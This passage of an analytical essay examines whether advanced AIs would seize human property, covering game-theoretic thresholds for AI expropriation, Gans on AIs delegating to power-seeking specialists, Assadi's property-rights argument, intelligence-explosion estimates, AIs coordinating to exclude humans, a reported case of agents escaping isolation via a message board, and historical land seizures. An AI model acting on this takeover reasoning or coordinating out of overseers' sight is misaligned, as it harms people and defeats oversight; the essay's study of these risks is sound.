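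Thompson gives a reason to expect people to stay useful. The AI's computing power might be better used to design spacecraft than to mine zinc, so it would leave the mining to people. This argument from comparative advantage fails if the land and energy that people use are worth more to the AI than what people make with them. Olson describes a similar case in early societies. Hunter-gatherer bands had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to cover the cost of guarding them. After AGI, people could end up in that position without becoming less productive, if the cost of supporting them rose.

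Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to do so if the harm were worse. But they would probably have nothing to bargain with if the AI needed nothing they had or could take whatever it needed.

### How patient an AI would be

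Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so most of its existence lies in the future. But Olson's argument depends on how long a ruler expects to stay in power, which can be much shorter than his life. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it. An AI that expected a newer system to replace it would have the same incentive. With S, T and s at 100, 30 and 10, even a perfectly patient AI would steal if it saw more than a 22% chance of losing control each period.

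Fast growth has a similar effect. If an AI can make whatever it seizes grow by 30% a year, 100 today is worth as much to it as 130 next year. Its discount factor is then about 0.77, just below the threshold, even if it doesn't mind waiting. Such an AI would keep taxing people only if the tax revenue also grew quickly.

Some researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that AIs with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that building such AIs could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that is already powerful has the most reason to take everything at once. Both claims can be true. A short-sighted AI has less reason to spend years acquiring power, but it treats people worse if it gets power anyway. It might gain power without planning to, for instance if its owners put it in charge of an army.

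### When the AI has one chance to take

In Thompson's last game, the AI can take from people only once, perhaps because many AIs have only a weak hold on the same territory, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. People move first, and decide whether to mine plenty of zinc or only enough for their own use. Their remaining defence is to mine only what they need, which leaves nothing worth stealing.

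If people mine plenty of zinc, the AI steals it. If they mine little, the AI can steal what there is, go elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc that people will mine later. Suppose these options are worth 10, 30 and 50 to the AI, but the 50 arrives only on delivery. Paying in advance is then worth 50β, where β is the AI's discount factor between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if β is at least 30/50, or 0.6, and otherwise goes elsewhere. People deliver what they owe because the AI would come back and plunder them if they didn't.

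The idea comes from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which studies west central Africa in the late nineteenth century using the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could rob most villages they visited. Villagers kept their stocks low by not collecting rubber and wax until someone had paid for them. They took payment in goods such as alcohol and tobacco, which they used up before the traders returned. Leeson adds that a trader who was owed goods had reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

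Credit protected some kinds of wealth much better than others. Slaves and livestock already existed, so villages could not protect them by delaying production. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, and many in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had largely replaced them.

This matters for AI because most of what people own already exists. An AI could steal houses, land, mines and data centres, but not next year's work. If this property were worth 40 to the AI in the example, the AI would pay in advance only if β were at least 0.8. Otherwise it would rob people instead of leaving them alone. If the property were worth 60, it would rob them however patient it was. Credit would mainly protect people's labour, whose share of income shrinks towards zero in Restrepo's model as computing grows.

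Villages that could not hide their wealth also demanded tribute before they would trade. In Leeson's model, a patient caravan pays up to the difference between what trade is worth to it and what it could steal. With β at 0.9, trade would be worth 45 to an AI that could steal existing property worth 40, so it would pay at most 5 in tribute. Tribute helped make up for what violent caravans took from a village, but it did not stop them from robbing it.

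Paying in advance also works only if nobody else takes the goods first. Leeson thinks such theft was uncommon in Africa, partly because a caravan would have had to know exactly when a village had gathered the goods it owed to another caravan. An AI that could watch every mine by satellite would know when the zinc was ready to take, so the AI that had paid for it would have to guard the mine or be able to punish the thief.

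Thompson says people are worse off in this game than when the AI has a long-term stake in their output. That seems inconsistent with his payoffs, in which a patient AI gives people the full value of trade and an impatient one leaves them alone. People do well in this game because Thompson assumes they begin with almost nothing an AI would want.

### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for people requires three conditions to hold at once:

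- People cannot impose credible punishments.
- They cannot leave for a rival AI.
- The AI is short-sighted.

He argues that if any one of these fails clearly enough, the AI will not take everything. But in his second game, people's ability to leave prevents theft only if the AI is patient. If δ is 0.5, the AI takes everything in the first period, and people then move to a rival that takes less. They lose their savings but can start again.

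The list also leaves out the assumption that people's continued work is worth more to the AI than what it could do with their resources. If that is false, an AI with no rivals and no fear of punishment would take everything, even if it were patient. A neighbouring AI might have no reason to admit refugees either, since it too could make better use of the land and energy they would need. The second and third games show at most that a patient AI that still needs human production would probably not destroy it.

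### An AI that cannot control its own delegates

Thompson assumes that the AI can become powerful without losing control of any other AIs that work for it. The economist Joshua Gans questions this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker at no cost. If a paperclip-making AI is the strongest party and always wants more resources, it ends up with all of them.

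Gans then asks how the AI would become the strongest. He makes two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
- To gain power, it needs a specialist whose goal is to accumulate power.

This specialist would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would keep all the resources it could get, including its creator's, and make no paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this leaves the specialist off, for the same reason that people have to fear switching on a superintelligence. The paperclip AI would still use AIs that do research, because they could not take anything from it. Gans concludes that it would remain too weak to seize resources and would have to get them by voluntary trade. This result is more hopeful than those of Thompson's second and third games, since people would keep their property and the AI's existence would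 leave nobody worse off.

An AI might avoid the problem by designing a specialist that wanted to hand over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep gathering power in case its creator needed more, and use up resources that the creator wanted for paperclips. He has no comparable answer for an AI that improves itself directly while keeping its original goals. He leaves open whether this is possible, and accepts that such an AI could take everything.

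His first assumption may also fail if an AI can copy itself. An AI that can run a thousand exact copies, all with the goal of making paperclips, may not need a specialist with a different goal. Thompson sets Gans's argument aside by assuming a superintelligence strong enough to control any AIs it delegates to.

Gans also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose the paperclip AI has 100 units of resources and a specialist could seize a million. If the AI cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on if it thinks its chance of receiving the million is greater than 1 in 10,000. An AI that expected its owners to delete it next week would accept even lower odds, because it would lose its 100 units anyway.

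Even if Gans is right, his argument covers only AIs that start out weak and have some goal other than power. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he says the greater risk is that a person will give an AI the goal of acquiring power and the AI will succeed.

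## Why AIs might spare owners who produce nothing: Assadi's argument

Salib, Goldstein and Thompson argue that AIs have reasons to spare people who make something the AIs want. Their argument does little to protect our retired teacher, who makes nothing and lives on her dividends, and after AGI nearly everyone could be in her position. Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to leave even her alone. If they robbed owners for being useless, every AI would have to fear being robbed once it became useless too.

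Assadi defended the argument at length in another of Filan's AXRP interviews, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs and so would lose business if people decided that AGI was too dangerous to build.

Assadi would give AIs the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts, and own anything a person can own, including shares and land. Only AIs with goals that persist from one situation to the next would qualify, and he thinks Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did not qualify. People could no longer own such AIs, but they could still own land and companies, including the companies that build AIs. He expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest the money.

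Assadi also thinks that paying AIs wages would push companies to build better-behaved AIs. A company that can't just keep what its AI earns needs an AI that wants to pay back the cost of its training. Filan objected that a company able to build such an AI could make it do whatever people want, and property rights would then add little. Assadi agreed this would be true if the control lasted forever, but he expects the values of AIs to drift over many generations, and he wants property rights to already be protecting people by the time that happens.

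### Why nobody confiscates Alaska

Everything in Alaska apart from federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win the civil war that followed. Assadi thinks these states hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but more out of fear. If they took everything from Alaskans, people in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. They would work and invest less, as Russians did after the Bolsheviks abolished most private property, and there would be less for everyone to buy.

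Assadi doesn't think this fear depends on human nature. Many hunter-gatherer bands made skilled hunters share their meat, and sometimes killed those who refused. Secure property came with large, complex economies, so AIs might need it even if they had none of our feelings.

Filan pointed out that Alaskans would fight back, and that other Americans are similar enough to them to imagine being next. It is unclear why an AI that does useful work should worry about a rule against owners who do none.

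Assadi answered with an example of three kinds of AI, A, B and C. All three do useful work, but A is the weakest and C the strongest. If progress continues, newer AIs will eventually do A's work better, and A will have savings but no job, like the people. If A had helped to rob people for being useless, it would have helped to set up the rule under which it would be robbed too.

How afraid would the AIs have to be? Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. This multiplies every AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h). But suppose the seizure also creates a probability q that each AI will later lose everything in the same way. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth is worse off after the seizure if:

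- (1 − q)/(1 − h) < 1, which means q > h

So the added risk has to be greater than the human share of wealth to deter a seizure. In the earlier example where people and AIs both earned 20% a year, people started with 90% of all wealth and had 23% after a century and 1% after two. At the start, only an added risk of more than 90% to each AI would deter a seizure. After two centuries, a risk just above 1% would be enough. Fear therefore protects people least in the early years, when they own nearly everything, and more as their share shrinks. Economic damage from a seizure would also help deter it. If the seizure destroyed a tenth of all wealth, the risk needed after a century would fall from 23% to about 14%.

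The value of q depends on what the AIs learn from watching people lose their property, so the calculation can't determine it. The AIs might conclude only that humans are at risk.

### If some AIs never become obsolete

AIs might keep getting upgrades and so never end up in our position. Assadi raised this possibility and asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading people would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, and nobody designed the human brain that way. He seems right, so people can't rely on upgrades to keep up with AIs.

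Assadi's other answer is that even AIs that are safe from seizure may depend on AIs that are not. Suppose the strongest AIs would gain 5 a year by seizing human property, and they currently pay weaker AIs 40 a year for work. If the weaker AIs feared that their own property could be seized next and demanded a quarter more pay to make up for the risk, the strongest AIs would pay an extra 10 a year, twice what they gained from the seizure.

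The strongest AIs might instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan thought conquest would tempt AIs more than it tempts people, since the other 49 states could not fill Alaska with copies of their own citizens. Assadi replied that AIs about to lose everything could wreck the data centre they run on. He also expects small, cheap AIs to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the conquerors would have to build more of them, but they could design the new ones not to mind what had happened to people. His reply works only if the weaker AIs have goals of their own and the stronger ones cannot easily replace them with more compliant workers.

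### Three rules that could replace ours

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, so his argument holds only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. He considers three rules they might prefer.

| Rule | What must be true to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Only one superintelligent AI owns property | No AI rapidly becomes able to do without everyone else |
| Only AIs with superhuman ability to coordinate own property | The best coordinators still have to guess what others will do, or still need AIs that coordinate less well |
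| Only AIs own property | AIs doubt that a rule against humans would stop at humans |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue on the book's website that AIs could coordinate without including people. They think it is hard to say whether one AI will dominate, but they consider a plan that needs several competing AIs "not off to a good start". They also argue that people would lose their property even if there were several AIs.

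### Whether one AI could leave everyone behind

An AI that can do everything itself has no trading partners who might be frightened off if it stole. Assadi says that if an AI could kill everyone by itself and build whatever it needed within days, it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. Writers who expected this scenario usually expected a fast takeoff, in which self-improving AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

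Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this process with a number called r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Once AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But ideas become harder to find as research goes on. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

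Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

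If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress gradually dies out, whereas if r is above 1, each takes less time. With r at 2, the simple model implies infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. Real software would reach some limit first, but it might be far beyond human ability by then.

Assadi thinks the evidence on r is very noisy. He most trusts the estimate from the chess program Stockfish, because researchers had a continuous record of accepted changes to its code. That estimate is also the lowest. In fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, although estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI.

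But the supply of chips and data was growing during those years. In a sudden software intelligence explosion, there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce their own data. They could do that for chess, where new facts can be discovered by computation alone, but not for geography, which requires observing the world. For these reasons, Assadi puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5–10%.

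### The evidence of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the possibility more seriously. The 22 authors include Davidson and Eth, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high after AIs took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

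These estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who are cautious about such work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they attribute the disagreement among experts to weak evidence from earlier studies, which relied on flawed data and models. The estimates also use historical data, so they don't directly answer Assadi's point about a fixed supply of chips.

The table above assumes that AIs already do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

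- The return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year.
- The gain in ability from better software. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, and each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The extra research effort that each point makes possible, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

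If r is 1, doubling the research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For the process to continue, those points must double the research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

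The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in another survey, each point added only about 4%. But the threshold falls as r rises, from about 13% if r is 1.2 to about 8% if r is 1.9, and the 9% estimate would exceed that lower threshold. The conclusion that AI hasn't crossed the threshold therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody knows well. The gain per point is also probably rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

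Two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities. They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Assadi's point about chips depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better software may be enough for an intelligence explosion if researchers can largely replace experiments with careful thought. If they can't, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips to become free. An explosion would then happen only if software progress fed on itself so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused one. Cunningham and colleagues say the data are inconclusive about which case is true. Chan and colleagues note that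 researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and might learn to do this better.

On this evidence, Assadi's 5–10% looks too confident. Central estimates of r are now above 1, and AI already speeds up AI research. His remaining defence is a shortage of chips, and nobody has measured its effect well. AI companies could do so by giving their research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and AI help. Watching for faster progress would be a poor test, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a process can start to amplify itself before the acceleration is visible.

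An explosion wouldn't necessarily leave only one AI, though. Several companies might go through one at the same time, or one AI might pull ahead slowly because nobody built a rival. Assadi thinks either case would be more dangerous than a slow takeoff with many AIs, but less dangerous than a single AI that improves very fast. The explosion might also be limited to some skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and slowly at others. An AI like that would still need others to run its mines and power stations. But they warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in power.

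Assadi expects AIs to need people for some time because AIs' abilities are so uneven. A person who solves very hard programming problems can usually do a junior programmer's job, but as of January 2026 he thought the best AIs could solve such problems and still not reliably do the job. If these gaps close one at a time, AIs will spend years working, saving and signing contracts alongside people before they stop needing people.

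### Whether AIs could make deals that people can't join

Suppose many AIs remain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have ways of trusting each other that people lack:

- They might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is honest.
- If their minds are too hard to read, they might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy.
- They might jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust to represent their interests.
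- They might merge into one mind to avoid costly competition.

People could not take part in the joint project, because they could not propose a trustworthy design or tell a good proposal from one designed to cheat them. AIs that trusted each other in these ways could check directly how other AIs treat owners, so they would not need the teacher's property as a signal.

Assadi answers that rational parties fail to agree for the reasons Fearon gave, private information and the inability to commit, and that greater intelligence doesn't remove either. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are more like brains than like provably correct programs, and they are opaque even to themselves. He also doubts that reading an AI's internal numbers gives AIs a clear advantage, since people can scan human brains too. Filan thinks researchers already understand AI networks better than brains, and Assadi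 agrees.

While a machine is being built to enforce a treaty, one party could hide a flaw in it that a less skilled party might be unable to find. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difficulty to explain why people would be left out. But it would also leave out weaker AIs, which couldn't check the design either. Those AIs would have reason to fear a rule that gave property only to the best coordinators. This supports Assadi's argument as long as the best coordinators still need the weaker AIs.

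Merging is harder for Assadi to dismiss. He told Filan that engineers can average two similar AI models but that he saw no obvious use for it. Hirshleifer's model suggests that merging could prevent wasteful fighting. Two equal rivals in the model spent a third of their resources on fighting when decisiveness was 0.5, and merging would save all of it. They would still have to agree on how much weight the merged mind gave to each one's goals, and each could exaggerate its strength to get a larger share. But once they had merged, neither would exist separately to break the agreement.

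AIs may also coordinate without any of this technology. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through an improvised message board. They all worked for one company, so the episode is little evidence that rivals with different goals could do the same.

Good coordination among AIs need not hurt people who coordinate less well. A man selling ice cream on a beach knows nothing about Amazon's contracts and software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks AIs of many skill levels, working alongside people in the same organisations, would respect simple property rights in the same way. But Amazon is subject to courts and police that neither it nor the ice cream seller controls. The comparison assumes something similar would still restrain the AIs.

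Filan suggested that AIs might discover something that is as important as language but that people could never learn. One candidate is the ability to simulate another party accurately. Assadi said he would happily run a thousand simulations of a possible business partner to see whether they would defraud him, but he thought that AIs could simulate people too. Filan also pointed out that several such discoveries would be safer for us than one. AIs that expect their successors to coordinate in ways they can't follow have reason to protect those left behind, while AIs that make the last such discovery needn't fear being left behind themselves.

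Assadi's view of AI coordination looks stronger for now, but Yudkowsky and Soares's looks stronger in the long run. To leave people out, AIs only need to trust each other enough that what happens to people no longer affects their plans, which doesn't require perfect trust. If AIs with different owners began to accept inspection of each other's networks in place of deposits, insurance or a record of honest dealing, that would be good evidence that they were reaching this level of trust.

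### Why people don't bargain with ants

Humans have taken land from almost every other species without worrying about the example it set. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people did not respect the property of dodos, and that animals have legal protection only where it suits human values and tastes. They expect AIs to see people as little more than statues, because AIs will think so much faster than people do.

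Assadi borrows a reply from Katja Grace, who argued that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they could understand an offer. AIs can already talk to us, so Assadi thinks this barrier won't keep them from trading with us.

Grace's point is a good answer to the claim that clever beings never trade with simple ones. It helps Assadi less, because his argument is about owners who have nothing to offer. We would not hire a talking ant that was no better than a machine at cleaning pipes. But language does let people hold titles, follow rules and keep agreements, so they can belong to the same legal system as the AIs before becoming useless.

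Filan then said that people who expect much stronger AIs could spare pigs in the hope that AIs will treat people well in turn, but he thought that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that animals don't respect each other's lives either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will always know that stronger AIs may follow. Filan's observation is only an impression of one group, but it counts slightly against Assadi's argument, because people who work on AI risk are the most likely to have considered how stronger AIs might treat them.

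### Whether AIs would draw the line at humans

The remaining rule, that only AIs own property, is the simplest. Two AIs can respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect every AI to prefer such a deal to a "joint hallucination" in which slow primates control almost everything.

This rule is the most serious threat to Assadi's argument, which depends on AIs worrying about their own retirement. AI A would have to worry if the rule separated the useful from the useless, because it will be useless once it is obsolete. But this rule separates AIs from humans, and an obsolete AI is still an AI, so q in the earlier calculation could be close to zero.

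Assadi questions whether AIs would divide the world into AIs and people. People can be naturally grouped in countless ways, and most of these divisions never lead to war. An AI that works for a hospital alongside doctors and other AIs may have more in common with them than with an AI that runs a rival hospital. Future alliances might therefore include both people and AIs, or divide one group of AIs from another. He thinks the surest way to unite AIs against people is to deny rights to all AIs, since slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people. He concludes from the fate of the Tasmanians, the Cherokee and others that the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a much weaker one.

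Mixed alliances may not last, though. While people contribute work, a hospital AI that betrays its human colleagues loses that work. Once people contribute only their property, every AI in every alliance would gain from the same rule change, one that let AIs take that property, and people would be the easiest members to drop. Assadi could still argue that an obsolete AI would notice that people lost their property because they were weak, and that it is weak too. Whether AIs would see it this way depends on their expectations, and we can't settle this from history because no human group has been in their position.

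Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city run by mice and expect its human residents to take it over. By the earlier calculation, the residents would be hard to deter because the mice own nearly everything. But the residents have no reason to fear that they will one day be in the mice's position, and Assadi's argument depends on that fear. The mice also govern the city, whereas Assadi needs people only to keep their property. The example is therefore stronger as a warning about human government than as a reply to Assadi.

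Even if nearly all AIs respected human property, a few might not. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of robbing people, and that one robbery would give the rest less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery would be 63%, and with 1,000 it would be more than 99%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but said AIs might police one another to protect the system. He still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at perhaps 5–10% if people follow his advice, and about twice that if they don't.

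Assadi's argument protects people only against losses that AIs can imagine suffering themselves. AIs could still take what people own through a law that applies equally to everyone. Suppose a data centre would pay $30,000 a year for the land under the teacher's house, and a government that AIs control taxes all land at what the highest bidder would pay. She has to sell, and if she spends the proceeds on another plot, the same tax soon takes those too. An obsolete AI that needs only a few chips would pay almost nothing, so it would have no reason to worry about the tax.

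To help decide between the two sides, researchers could let AI agents with separate goals trade for a long time, then have one rob an owner who no longer contributes anything. The victim would be a person in half the trials and an obsolete AI in the other half. If the other agents became equally wary of the thief in both cases, this would support Assadi. If they shunned it only for robbing the AI, they would be distinguishing between people and AIs as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Agents that companies have trained to be considerate might behave better in the test than later AIs would with real wealth at stake, so the evidence would be stronger if the result held as the agents grew more capable and the prize grew larger.

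## When stronger groups took weaker groups' property: three historical cases

People have often taken the property of groups too weak to stop them. Assadi predicts that the takers will come to fear for their own property, and will work and invest less as a result. Evidence for this has to show that taking from outsiders made property less safe among the takers, not just that the seizure was expensive or deadly.

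The three cases are the loss of Native American land to the United States, the British colonisation of Tasmania, and War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to run Russia without private trade or industry.

### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines why white settlers sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes fought them for it. Purchase was common. Americans had paid some $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, according to a passage of the paper cited in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an Independent Institute essay strongly hostile to the federal government.

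Anderson and McChesney argue that settlers compared the cost of fighting with the cost of bargaining. For example, a tribe might ask 40 for land worth 100 to settlers, who would win a fight 80% of the time.

| | Settlers fight for themselves | The army does most of the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of land won | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of fighting to the settlers | 30 | 5 |
| Gain from fighting | 50 | 75 |
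| Gain from buying at 40 | 60 | 60 |

Settlers do better by buying land than by taking it if they have to do the fighting themselves. This reverses once the army does most of the fighting, even if the war costs the country as much as before.

*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, published in The American Conservative, describes two changes that made fighting more attractive to settlers. The first was their move west onto the Plains. Eastern tribes mostly farmed, and their neighbours recognised their land rights, so a buyer knew whom to pay. Plains tribes followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim to any one place, which made bargaining more difficult. The second change was the growth of a permanent army. Settlers had previously relied on themselves or on local militias, whose members had farms and shops to return to. A standing army let settlers pass the cost of fighting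 to taxpayers, and its officers' careers and budgets grew with war.

The counts of treaties and battles broadly fit this account. According to a summary by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short account of the paper, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830. Anderson later estimated how wars affected the number of battles. He found almost 11 more a year after the Mexican War of 1846–48 and about 25 more after the Civil War, according to Birzer (2017) in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*.

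This timing doesn't prove that the army caused the change. The Mexican War also gave the United States a vast western territory, home to many nations that had never dealt with its government, so more fighting was likely in any case. The army shrank for about a decade after 1867, while the wars on the Plains continued. Congress ended treaty-making by law in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having no say in treaties.

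### How force lowered the price of land

A treaty is also not necessarily a voluntary sale. In the example, settlers will pay up to 50 for the land if they must fight for themselves, but no more than 25 once the army fights for them. A tribe that knows this may accept 20 to avoid a war, leaving a treaty on record and no battle. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the terms of the treaties and concluded that the government did use its military strength to pay less.

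Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that Anderson and McChesney treat raiding and trading as alternatives, when settlers usually combined them. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats and driving away game. The Native group then decides how strongly to resist. The settlers offer a price only after that, and war follows if the group refuses it.

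Violence before an offer lowers the price a group will accept for its land. Suppose a group values staying on its land at 100 and has a 40% chance of keeping it in a war. Ignoring what else it would lose in a war, it will not sell for less than 40. If hunger and disease cut its chance to 20%, it will sell for 20. The model also predicts that outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price. This suggests that people facing stronger AIs would get better terms if some AIs took their side, even if those AIs could not win a war for them.

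In 1851, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, at the low price of about 6 cents an acre, and the US government then failed to pay as promised. When they tried to take the land back after a crop failure in 1862, the government defeated them within about a month and hanged 38 men.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee tried to protect their land by adopting the institutions of their stronger neighbours. They had treaties with the federal government. They founded a capital at New Echota in 1825 and adopted a written constitution in 1827 (New Georgia Encyclopedia, *Cherokee Removal*). They also made selling national land a capital offence. Supporters of removal claimed that the Cherokee had made little economic progress, but *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart 1995) found that most Cherokee households grew more food than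 they needed.

Georgia responded by claiming authority over Cherokee territory. Between 1827 and 1831, its legislature passed laws purporting to abolish the Cherokee government and began dividing the land into lots for white Georgians. The discovery of gold made the land even more valuable. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia carried on and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it.

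In 1835, a minority of Cherokee leaders signed a treaty giving up the land, over the objections of the Cherokee government. The price was $5 million for about 7.9 million acres, or 63 cents an acre, when the federal government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. In 1838, the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to march to what is now Oklahoma, and many died on the way.

*The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates what removal cost and who paid. It puts deaths well below the usual figure of 4,000. The Cherokee's largest loss was the value of land for which they received no compensation, followed by lost farm output. Relative to a year's income, removal cost them more than any major war has cost Americans. *March of Tears* (2018), a blog post, quotes the paper's estimate of the total social cost as about $9.24 million in 1838 dollars. American taxpayers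 bore roughly 44% of this.

Expropriation can be too expensive for a country and still very profitable for the group that demands it. An exhibition text republished by Bunk reports that removing Native nations from the South cost more than 40 times the original estimate and took up a fifth of the federal budget in 1837 and 1838. The people who gained the land did not pay most of that bill. According to the same text, removal opened the way for the cotton boom, which enslaved workers produced, and Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per person than any other state.

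Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even for those who took the land. He prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which encouraged Native Americans to farm more intensively so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without much harm. He argues that Jackson's breach of the treaties made other tribes trust American offers less, and so made later wars worse. This is plausible, but the growth of the army and the move onto the Plains could also explain those wars. Even if Assadi is right, fear among other Native nations doesn't support his argument about AIs, which requires the breach to frighten other settlers.

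He blames Jackson's decision partly on racism and partly on the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. The second reason suggests that after AGI, a government of well-behaved AIs might want to respect human property but lack the means, or the will, to stop other AIs from taking it.

### Whether the settlers' own property became less secure

Georgia was careful about property among its white citizens while it took Cherokee land, and there is little sign that the taking weakened their property rights. The economists Bleakley and Ferrie explain that the state had distributed land by lottery since 1805 because of public anger over a corruption scandal around 1800. Nearly every adult white man in Georgia entered the 1832 lottery for Cherokee land, so most of the people who might have objected had a chance to gain. A typical prize was worth about as much as median wealth.

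A bribery scandal in Georgia led to stronger property rights for white buyers. In the 1790s, the state's legislators took bribes to sell a huge area of land to private companies, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers who had paid for it in good faith. The Court thus protected white buyers from confiscation, though Native nations had not yet given up much of the land.

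Settlers also protected each other's claims where there was hardly any government. Before federal surveyors arrived, they formed land clubs that recorded claims, settled disputes and shunned anyone who broke the rules. After 1848, miners in California made similar agreements to defend each other's claims, but anyone could take the claim of a miner who broke the rules. Some of this land was still Native territory, or had been very recently. Ignoring Native claims evidently did not lead the settlers to consider their own worthless.

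A market in land also developed. Weiman (2009), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, shows that organised trading in public land let large slaveholders buy the best cotton soils on the Georgia frontier, often before they moved there. This pushed poorer white farmers onto worse land, but they lost out to richer buyers in a working market. Slaveholders probably would not have paid for land in advance if they had expected Georgia to take it from them next.

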